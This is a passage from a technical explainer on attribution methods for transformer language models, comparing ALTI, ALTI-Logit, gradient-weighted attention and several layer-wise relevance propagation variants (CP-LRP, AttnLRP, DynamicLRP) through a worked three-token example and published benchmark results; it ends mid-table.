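$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_k\rVert_1\big)}$$

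where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values instead of squares. For the head's output of 1.9, the terms 2.0, 0.3 and −0.4 lie at distances of 0.1, 1.6 and 2.3. Subtracting these from 1.9 leaves 1.8, 0.3 and a negative number that becomes zero, so A gets 86% of the credit, B gets 14% and C gets none.

ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices across layers, as rollout does with attention weights. It doesn't need to assume an equal split, because the residual vector is part of $z_j$ for the position's own token and counts according to its actual size and direction. However, the scores still describe how each layer mixes its inputs, and they are the same for every possible next token.

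### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, make the map depend on the output by bringing in gradients. Their first version multiplies the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each attention weight by a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation. A simpler version, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, uses the attention weights themselves:

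$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, the plus sign means replacing negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ means averaging over the heads of a layer. The map $R$ starts as the identity matrix, since each position initially contains only its own token, and the method updates it at each layer, starting from the bottom. A classifier usually makes its prediction from one special position, and the row of $R$ for that position gives the token scores.

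For the single head, the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight is the token's value. Multiplying these gradients by the weights gives 2.0, 0.3 and −0.4, and the method sets the negative product to zero. If the model had a second output equal to the negative of the first, its map would be 0, 0 and 0.4. The gradient at a layer also reflects all the computation above it, including the feed-forward blocks that rollout ignores.

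Discarding negative numbers before averaging can make a token look important when it has no net effect. If one head uses a token to raise the output by 0.4 and another uses it to lower the output by 0.4, the map gives the token an average of 0.2. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) instead tries keeping the complete gradient, which would give C a score of −0.4, and taking its absolute value, which would give C a score of 0.4.

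The identity matrix can also distort the scores. Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients usually makes the attention part small, and for models that combine text and images they rescale it to match the identity matrix. Without this rescaling, the position from which the model reads its answer keeps a score of at least 1 for its own token. This is harmless when the position holds a marker with no meaning, but in a model like GPT-2 the position holds the last word of the prompt, so that word's score is inflated.

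### Splitting the logit with ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, starts from the logit and uses no gradients. It has four steps.

1. Write the final vector at the last position as the sum of everything the model added to the residual stream there: the last token's embedding, the output of each attention block and the output of each feed-forward block.
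2. Multiply each term by $U_w$, the output vector of the chosen token. Each term now has a score in logits.
3. Split each attention block's score among the positions it read from. This is exact if the attention weights and the standard deviation in the normalisation count as constants, an assumption that CP-LRP, a form of relevance propagation, also makes.
4. Divide each position's score among the input tokens, using ALTI's estimate of how much of each token the vector at that position contains.

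Write $z^l_j$ for the vector that position $j$ contributes to the attention output of layer $l$, and $M^{l-1}_{js}$ for the share of token $s$ in the vector that enters that layer at position $j$. The score of token $s$ is

$$R_s = \sum_l \sum_j M^{l-1}_{js}\,\big(z^l_j \cdot U_w\big)$$

In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the score of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

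A simpler version, called Logit, skips the fourth step and treats each position as if it still held only its own token. In tests on GPT-2, the full method did better when the deciding word was far from the prediction, while Logit did better when a word such as "these" came directly before the prediction.

If the three-token head writes directly to the logit and its inputs are unmixed, the first three steps give 2.0, 0.3 and −0.4. These are the only scores in this comparison that add up to the output and keep C's sign:

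| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Length of the weighted value | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.70 |
| ALTI | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| ALTI-Logit | 2.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 1.90 |

In a full model, the token scores don't add up to the logit, because ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' outputs back to any token. According to Arras and colleagues, the token scores and the feed-forward scores together make up the logit, apart from bias terms. If feed-forward blocks contribute 7 to a logit of 12, the token scores add up to the other 5.

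The part the method leaves out can include the decision that the user wants to explain. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* found individual feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 that raise the scores of singular nouns after "this" or "that", and others that do the same for plural nouns after "these" or "those". When GPT-2 completes "William described this" with "movie" instead of "movies", one of these neurons adds to the difference between the two words' scores. It does so because the last word is "this", but the method gives "this" no credit for that addition. The paper recommends the method as a debugging tool to use alongside others, not as a definitive explanation.

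### Following routes and vectors through the network

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses similar contributions to draw a graph. Its nodes are the vectors at each position and layer, and its edges show which vectors contributed to which. The method starts at the prediction and works back through the layers, keeping only the edges whose contribution exceeds a threshold. The resulting graph shows how much a word mattered and the path by which it influenced the output.

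*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used these graphs alongside path patching, which swaps internal activations between two nearly identical prompts. A researcher can draw a graph for any text without a second prompt, but the graphs tend to be larger than the circuits that patching finds and to include more general-purpose components. An edge shows that one vector made up much of another, but the first vector may not have carried the information behind the answer.

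ALTI-Logit has a related problem in its fourth step, which treats a vector as a uniform blend. Suppose C's value of −2 consists of +1 that an earlier layer copied from A and −3 from C itself, and ALTI gives each token a share of one half. The head weights this value by 0.2, so the value contributes −0.4, and ALTI-Logit assigns −0.2 to each token. Tracing the two parts separately gives +0.2 to A and −0.6 to C.

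DePass (2025) splits every vector into a sum of components, for example one for each input token, and passes them through the network in parallel. With the attention weights fixed, an attention block acts on each component separately, and the results add up to the block's actual output. In the example, A would score 2.2, B 0.3 and C −0.6, which still add up to 1.9.

DePass also passes the components through the feed-forward blocks, holding each neuron's activation fixed and dividing the neuron's output among the components. Tokens can then receive credit that ALTI-Logit leaves unassigned, such as the credit for "this". But the nonlinear function doesn't split into a sum, so the division needs a rule. If a neuron is active only when two words are both present, dividing its output equally gives each word half the credit, although removing either word would eliminate the whole effect.

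## Relevance propagation with attention held fixed

Tracing tokens through a feed-forward block requires a rule for dividing each neuron's output among its inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) applies such a rule at every layer, working backward from the output score. It divides the score among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each of those amounts among the inputs of the layer below, and so on down to the tokens. The amount that reaches a neuron or a token is its relevance.

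Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Their main requirement was conservation at every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

where layer 1 holds the pixels. In one test, they gave a digit classifier a handwritten 2 and passed back its score for "6". The lower part of the digit received positive relevance, while the arc at the top, which a 6 doesn't have, received negative relevance.

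Many different rules conserve relevance. Bach and colleagues divide a layer's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their signed contributions. Using the absolute size of each contribution would also preserve the total, but every input would get the same sign as the output, so no pixel could count as evidence against the prediction. They consider this unrealistic for most classifiers.

### Dividing one neuron's relevance

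A neuron $j$ first computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, so input $i$ contributes $x_i w_{ij}$ and the bias contributes $b_j$. The epsilon rule passes back

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.

A neuron with inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 3 and −2, and a bias of 1 has a sum of 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. If the network doubles this sum to get an output of 10, the neuron's relevance is 10. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the first input receives 6/5 of that relevance, or 12, and the second receives −2/5, or −4, for a total of 8. The bias absorbs the other 2 because it supplied a fifth of the sum and has no input below it to receive the relevance.

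The scores of a real network therefore add up to the output only approximately. Arras and colleagues suggest checking an implementation by setting every bias in the model to zero, which should make the sum exact.

The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ also absorbs relevance, mostly where contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −6.9, the neuron's sum would be only 0.1 and its relevance 0.2. Without $\varepsilon$, the rule would split this relevance into 12 and −13.8 for the inputs and 2 for the bias. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 doubles the divisor and halves all three, so half of the neuron's relevance is absorbed. In the original neuron, the same $\varepsilon$ would absorb only 2%.

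Bach and colleagues also proposed an alpha-beta rule, which divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. Its simplest form ignores the negative ones. The original neuron would then pass 8.57 to the first input and nothing to the second, with 1.43 going to the bias. Arras and colleagues note that the epsilon rule has worked well for language, while rules like alpha-beta suit image networks better.

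### The justification from Taylor expansions

The choice among these rules was at first mostly a matter of trial and error. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a derivation. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear function. If the point $\tilde{x}$ is a root, meaning that the output there is zero, then

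$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. For a classifier that detects buildings, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred out.

Finding such a root for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible. Bach and colleagues add that a nearby root can look identical to the original image, in which case the difference between them explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately, which makes a root much easier to find. For image networks, this gave rules similar to the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, with specific values for settings that people had picked by hand.

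Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use a more general version that doesn't need a root. They expand a layer's function at any reference point and write it as

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the slope at the reference point and $\tilde{b}_j$ collects everything else, including the approximation error. Each term receives its share of the relevance. For a linear layer, the slopes are the weights and $\tilde{b}_j$ is the ordinary bias, so the result is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. For a nonlinear function, $\tilde{b}_j$ can absorb relevance even if the layer has no bias.

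The scores depend heavily on the reference point. For the neuron above, the nearest root is at about (0.85, 1.77). Expanding there gives the second input a positive score, because its weight is negative and its value of 1 is below the root's 1.77.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ | 12 | −4 | 2 |
| Positive contributions only | 8.57 | 0 | 1.43 |
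| Taylor expansion at the nearest root | 6.92 | 3.08 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 10. So a Taylor expansion can justify a rule once someone has chosen the reference point, but choosing that point poses the same problem as choosing a baseline for integrated gradients.

### Activation functions

After computing $z_j$, a neuron applies a nonlinear activation function $g$. Because $g$ has one input and one output, LRP doesn't need to divide the relevance and passes it through unchanged. Arras and colleagues call this the identity rule.

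The identity rule amounts to treating the ratio $g(z)/z$ as a constant. For ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, LRP with $\varepsilon = 0$ is therefore the same as gradient times input and has the same problem with saturation. For example, for the saturating function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, it assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and none to $x$.

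Gradient times input and the identity rule differ for smoother functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses. At $z = -1$, GELU returns −0.159, so the ratio of output to input is 0.159, but the slope is −0.083. Gradient times input would reverse the sign of the relevance at this neuron and roughly halve its size, while the identity rule would leave it unchanged.

### Normalisation and attention as linear layers

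Transformers also need rules for normalisation and attention. Achtibat and colleagues report that early attempts to apply the standard rules to attention could be numerically unstable and broke conservation. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found a simpler solution. They treat one quantity in normalisation and one in attention as constants, which makes both operations linear, so the epsilon rule applies.

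In LayerNorm, the constant is the standard deviation. Ali and colleagues prove that without this step, gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance:

$$\sum_i R_i^{\text{in}} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\eta + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R_i^{\text{out}}$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny number that the layer adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\eta = 0.00001$, the total shrinks by a factor of about 100,000. This happens because doubling every entry of the vector barely changes the normalised result, so the slope in that direction is almost zero.

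The individual scores need not be small, though. RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). For the first output, 0.85, gradient times input gives the two input entries scores of 0.54 and −0.54, which cancel. With the divisor held constant, the scores are 0.85 and 0.

Holding the divisor constant restores conservation, but it gives the second entry a score of zero even though that entry lowers the output. If the second entry were 0 instead of 4, the divisor would fall to 2.12 and the output would rise to 1.41.

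In attention, the constants are the attention weights. This form of LRP is usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. For each entry of the value vectors, the relevance that position $s$ receives is

$$R_s = \sum_t \frac{a_{ts}\, v_s}{o_t}\, R_t$$

In the three-token example, the head's relevance is its output, 1.9, which is divided into 2.0 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.4 for C. Gradient times embedding gave the tokens a total of 2.75. Ali and colleagues trace such a surplus to the covariance between the attention logits and the values, which is 0.85 in the example. This covariance is added once through the keys and again through the query, so counting the query's score as well would bring the total to 3.60, almost twice the output.

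CP-LRP removes the surplus by giving the query and the keys no relevance, so it can't show why the model attended where it did. If all three tokens had equal attention, the output would be 1, the average of their values. The other 0.9 comes from how the head distributed its attention. If an earlier question in the prompt had shaped the query so that the head attended more to A, the question would get no relevance for that, however much it mattered. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance through the attention weights.

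Ali and colleagues compared the summed scores with the model's output on film reviews and digit images. The sums from their method matched the output closely, apart from small gaps that they attribute to biases. With gradient times input, the sums for the digit images were almost anticorrelated with the output.

An insertion test of each step separately measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On one set of film reviews, random order scored 0.664 and gradient times input 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding only the standard deviation constant raised it to 0.907, and holding both constant gave 0.908. The normalisation step alone beat the attention step alone on all nine datasets. Most of the improvement over gradient times input therefore came from normalisation, so these results are weak evidence for ignoring the queries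 and keys. The experiments didn't use the identity rule for activation functions, so they don't test the complete method.

Ali and colleagues then applied both steps to a public sentiment classifier, attributing the difference between its positive and negative outputs to the names in film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed the prediction most toward positive included "lee" and "barry", while those that pushed it most toward negative included "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan". They argue that this approach avoids the unnatural sentences that inserting names into templates can produce. But the scores leave out any effect a name has on attention to other words, so swapping names in real reviews would still be a useful check.

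### Computing LRP with ordinary gradients

Ali and colleagues point out that these rules can be applied without a special backward pass, by marking the chosen quantities as constants, running the usual gradient calculation, and multiplying each gradient by its input. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the function `detach()` marks a quantity as constant. It stops gradients from passing through the quantity but leaves its value unchanged, so the model's predictions stay the same.

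The proof for a linear layer takes one line. Suppose the relevance of neuron $j$ is already its value times its gradient, $R_j = z_j\, \partial f / \partial z_j$. By the chain rule,

$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

which is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. The assumption holds at the output, where the gradient of $f$ with respect to itself is 1, so it carries down through every linear layer.

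For an activation function, the program replaces $g(z)$ with $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ and detaches the bracketed ratio. The gradient with respect to $z$ is that ratio times the gradient with respect to $g(z)$. Multiplying by $z$ gives $g(z)$ times the gradient with respect to $g(z)$, which is the relevance received from the layer above. Detaching the standard deviation and the attention weights turns the remaining operations into linear layers, which the first proof covers.

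This version also needs no stabiliser for sums close to zero, because the backward pass carries the ratio $R_j / z_j$ as a gradient and never divides by $z_j$. But the gradients are those of a simplified network with some parts frozen, so they don't measure the real model's sensitivity to its inputs.

Detaching also saves time because the backward pass has less to compute. On film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation with both steps, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient times input.

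Arras and colleagues built a toolbox called LRPx on this principle and compared its speed with that of LXT, the library released with AttnLRP. The version of LXT they tested replaced PyTorch's backward function for every layer and computed the relevance explicitly. Both toolboxes ran the same method, AttnLRP, but LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

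The comparison dates from early 2025. LXT's documentation now describes its rule-by-rule version as "explicit but slow" and lists it separately from the standard quickstart, so the gap may no longer apply to ordinary use. The documentation also says that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific purposes.

### Assigning rules to individual operations

With either toolbox, someone has to adapt the code for each new kind of model. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) try to avoid this with DynamicLRP. When PyTorch runs a model, it records each operation, such as multiplication or addition, in a computation graph that it later uses to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP goes backward through this graph from the output and applies a relevance rule to each operation. It has rules for 47 operations, and a new model that uses only those needs no new code.

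The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients need. For an addition, $c = a + b$, both slopes are 1 whatever the inputs are, so PyTorch doesn't keep $a$ and $b$. A rule that divides relevance according to their sizes can't run without them. DynamicLRP handles this with a placeholder called a promise:

1. At the addition, it stores the relevance of $c$ and opens one branch for each missing input.
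2. Each branch continues backward through the graph. At every operation that lacks stored values, it records how to compute the operation forward and how to pass relevance back through it.
3. When a branch reaches an operation whose output it can recover from stored values, it runs the recorded forward steps on that output to reconstruct $a$ or $b$.
4. Once both inputs are known, it divides the stored relevance and sends each share through the recorded backward steps to the point its branch has reached.

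If $a$ is a rearranged copy of a matrix product, the branch for $a$ records the rearrangement, finds the stored matrices, multiplies them and rearranges the result. It doesn't have to rerun the whole model.

Residual connections can cause a deadlock. One branch may need a value from an operation that can't proceed until it receives relevance from the other branch, and that relevance can't move until the missing value is found. DynamicLRP solves this by searching ahead along the branches for missing values before passing any relevance through them. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time still scales with the size of the graph as it does in an ordinary backward pass.

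The detach method doesn't have this problem, because an addition passes gradients to both inputs unchanged and the multiplication by activations can wait until the end. DynamicLRP needs $a$ and $b$ at once because it passes relevance itself. The rule that Lee and Millan Arias give for addition also uses absolute values:

$$R_a = R_c\, \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}, \qquad R_b = R_c\, \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}$$

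If $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and the relevance of $c$ is 2, the absolute version assigns 1.5 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$, while the epsilon rule assigns 3 and −1. The absolute version keeps scores from growing when large terms cancel, but it credits $b$ with raising an output that it lowered. Bach and colleagues had rejected this kind of sharing as unrealistic. This matters especially in a transformer, where every block adds its output to the residual stream.

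Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models, including language, image and speech models, and DynamicLRP had rules for 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in their graphs. This shows the method can run on these models, but they tested its faithfulness on only four. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP, with an area of 1.46 between the LeRF and MoRF deletion curves. It was about 60% faster than AttnLRP but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB. On an older image network, it scored slightly higher than Zennit, an established LRP library, but ran about a quarter slower.

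The text experiments used models that answer questions by marking a span of a passage. With RoBERTa, the token with the highest relevance was inside the model's chosen answer 97% of the time. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because RoBERTa scores each possible start and end of an answer from the vector at that position, and the residual stream carries information about the position's own token directly to that vector. A method could pass this test without finding the words elsewhere in the passage that led the model to its answer.

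## Relevance propagation through the attention weights

CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant. In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues add two rules to send relevance through these weights, one for the product of a weight and a value and one for the softmax that computes the weights.

### Splitting a product

A head's output is the sum of the terms $a_{ts} v_s$, and the epsilon rule can divide the output's relevance among those terms. Each term's relevance then has to be split between the weight $a_{ts}$ and the value $v_s$. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor with the other held constant would give both factors the term's full relevance, which would double the relevance at every attention block.

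Achtibat and colleagues derive an equal split of relevance between two multiplied inputs in two ways. In a Taylor expansion of $x_1 x_2$ at the actual inputs, the slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$ and the slope for $x_2$ is $x_1$, so each input's term is the full product. These terms add up to twice the product, so the expansion also includes a constant of $-x_1 x_2$. Dividing that constant equally between the inputs leaves each with half the product. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same answer, because the product is zero when either input is zero. With $N$ factors, each receives $1/N$ of the relevance.

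Combining this with the epsilon rule gives

$$R_{a_{ts}} = \sum_p \frac{a_{ts}\, v_{sp}}{2\,o_{tp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{tp}, \qquad R_{v_{sp}} = \sum_t \frac{a_{ts}\, v_{sp}}{2\,o_{tp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{tp}$$

where $p$ numbers the entries of the value vectors and $R_{tp}$ is the relevance of entry $p$ of the output at position $t$. In the three-token example, the terms are 2.0, 0.3 and −0.4. The values therefore receive 1.0, 0.15 and −0.2, and the weights receive the same amounts.

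The equal split depends on zero being a sensible baseline for both factors, which is doubtful for attention weights because they must add up to 1. If the baseline for A's weight were one third, as under equal attention, the Shapley calculation would assign 0.33 to the weight and 1.67 to the value.

### The softmax rule

Relevance then passes from the weights to the attention logits. Achtibat and colleagues use a first-order expansion of the softmax at the actual logits. A small increase in logit $e_i$ raises the weight $a_i$ at a rate of $a_i(1-a_i)$ and lowers every other weight $a_j$ at a rate of $a_i a_j$. Multiplying these slopes by the logit and passing back relevance in proportion gives

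$$R_{e_i} = e_i \Big( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j} \Big)$$

For A, this is 0.916 × (1.0 − 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.481. B receives −0.055, and C receives nothing because its logit is 0. The total is 0.426, down from the 0.95 that reached the weights.

The constant term of the expansion absorbs the other 0.524. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ logits of zero still gives every token a weight of $1/N$, which acts like a built-in bias. They count the absorbed relevance as preserved, though no token receives it.

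Earlier versions of LRP passed all the relevance to the logits, either by sharing the constant term equally or by passing each weight's relevance straight to its logit. This can produce huge scores when a logit is close to 0, because the next rule divides by the logit. For example, C's weight has a relevance of −0.2, which would go to a logit of 0. If that logit is the sum of +1 and −1 and $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, the two terms receive about −200,000 and +200,000. In a test on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, both approaches produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

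AttnLRP's rule avoids the explosion, but it has a problem with shifts. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged, yet it changes the logits' relevance:

| Where the relevance is | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 1.0 | 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Attention weights | 1.0 | 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Attention logits | 0.481 | −0.055 | 0 | 0.426 |
| Attention logits, after adding 1 to each | 1.006 | −0.190 | −0.390 | 0.426 |
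| Attention logits, after subtracting 1 from each | −0.044 | 0.080 | 0.390 | 0.426 |

After the subtraction, C has the largest share, even though the head's behavior is unchanged. Whether the tokens' scores change depends on where the shift comes from. A bias term in the key map can add the same amount to every logit, but the epsilon rule assigns the extra relevance to the bias, so the tokens' scores stay the same. If the shift comes from a component that all the token vectors share, the tokens keep the altered scores. A key map that ignored this component would give the same attention weights but different scores.

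The rule also loses relevance when attention is concentrated. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the slopes of the softmax are close to zero, and the constant term absorbs almost all the relevance assigned to the attention weights. The value still gets half of the head's relevance, but only a quarter remains after two such heads in a row, whereas CP-LRP would keep all of it. AttnLRP therefore probably assigns less relevance to information that moves between positions several times on its way to the output.

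Achtibat and colleagues keep Ali and colleagues' rule for normalisation and derive it from an expansion around zero. They expand the softmax at the actual input, but doing the same for normalisation would lose nearly all the relevance. They have reasons for each choice, though the framework doesn't fix a single reference point for all operations.

### From logits to queries and keys

Each logit is a sum of products of query and key entries, so the product rule applies again and splits the logit's relevance equally between the query and the key. In the example, the keys of A, B and C receive 0.240, −0.027 and 0, and the query receives 0.213.

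Adding the values' relevance gives 1.24 for A, 0.12 for B and −0.20 for C. Part of the query's relevance of 0.213 can now reach an earlier question that shaped the query. In a model that reads from left to right, the query would come from the last token, C. C's total would then be 0.01, because the 0.213 it receives for directing attention toward A nearly cancels its −0.20.

About 1.38 of the head's initial relevance of 1.9 reaches the vectors below it. AttnLRP assigns the queries and keys less than half of the 0.9 that comes from how the head distributed its attention.

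AttnLRP is close to gradient times input. Its softmax rule gives the same result as ordinary gradients, and its product rule halves the gradients at each multiplication, so a program can run AttnLRP in one backward pass by changing a few derivatives. Gradient times input counts the value, key and query paths in full, for a total of 3.60 in this head, while AttnLRP counts half of the value path and a quarter of each of the others.

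*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to score the inputs of forecasting models. It averages the absolute relevance over many samples as a stand-in for the average squared gradient. The two measures can rank inputs differently because relevance depends on both an input's size and the model's sensitivity to it.

### Results in the original evaluation

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on a vision transformer that classified 3,200 photographs. They also tested it on Llama 2, which classified film reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, with 4,000 samples for each task. The score in these three tests is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, so higher is better.

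They also asked Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL questions about a passage. Here the score is the share of correctly answered questions for which the token with the highest relevance lies inside the answer.

| Method | Photographs | Film reviews | Next word | Answers, Mixtral | Answers, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
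| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP has the best score in every column, tied with gradient-weighted attention in the last. Its large gain on photographs comes mostly from a change to the vision model's linear layers rather than from how it handles attention. Achtibat and colleagues replaced the epsilon rule in those layers with a gamma rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. CP-LRP with the same change scored 6.06, almost as high as AttnLRP's 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in such models when speed matters.

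The text results are better evidence for the new rules, because both methods used the epsilon rule there. The gap is largest on Mixtral, where AttnLRP found the answer 96% of the time and CP-LRP 50%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to Mixtral's design. Mixtral uses another softmax to choose a few of several feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token, and these blocks multiply two computed quantities, so AttnLRP's rules also apply outside attention.

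As Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, the question-answering test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model may rely on words outside the answer. They also measured how well the tokens with positive scores overlapped with the answer. On Mixtral, a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time scored 0.83 on this measure, against AttnLRP's 0.72. The comparison may also have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage by using only 20 steps, the low end of the usual range.

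AttnLRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many tokens the input has, if the program stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest. Memory use then grows with the square root of the number of layers. Removing tokens one at a time doesn't need this extra memory, but the number of passes grows with the number of tokens.

### Different scores for the same function

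In October 2025, You and colleagues showed that the product rule violates implementation invariance. Their example is again the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which a network can compute in two ways:

| Order of computation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The last multiplication splits the 24 in half. One half goes to the number outside the brackets, and the other is divided among the numbers inside.

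Linear attention, which omits the softmax, has the same structure. The model can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same product, but the values receive half of the relevance in the first case and a quarter in the second.

You et al. built both versions as small networks with the same weights and trained them to read handwritten digits, reaching 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both versions identical scores, as its formula guarantees. But implementation invariance doesn't ensure agreement with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP had correlations of 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other.

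Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP applies its rules to whichever operations PyTorch records, so it could have a similar problem when two programs group the steps of the same calculation differently.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary transformers. A softmax separates the query-key product from the values, so a programmer can't regroup them. Moving a fixed weight matrix from one side of the attention step to the other doesn't change the scores, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. The order matters only when three or more input-dependent quantities are multiplied together. AttnLRP's formula for $N$ factors would also solve the toy problem if a program treated the product as one operation, because each number would then receive 8.

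The objection also applies to CP-LRP. When two inputs are multiplied, CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to the one the network uses as the value.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. then compared the methods on BERT, using short sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time, measured the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also measured the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves.

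| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP. This is surprising, because masking a token changes where the model attends, which AttnLRP is meant to account for and CP-LRP ignores. AttnLRP does slightly better, however, on the gap between the deletion curves. On IMDB, their correlations with leave-one-out are nearly the same, and CP-LRP has a somewhat larger gap.

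You et al. blame the softmax rule and suggest two possible errors. First, a softmax still spreads attention evenly when its inputs carry no information, and relevance may follow that default. This objection seems to apply better to methods that share out the constant term than to AttnLRP, which gives no relevance to logits of zero. Second, the slope at the current logits can be a poor predictor of what happens when a token is removed.

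The three-token example supports the second explanation. Masking a token is equivalent to lowering its logit to minus infinity, whereas AttnLRP multiplies the slope by the logit's distance from zero. C's logit is zero, so the softmax rule gives C no relevance, even though masking it raises the output by 0.98.

To find where the errors arise, You and colleagues used AttnLRP but switched to CP-LRP's treatment of attention in selected layers of BERT, which has 12:

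| Layers that skip the softmax | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
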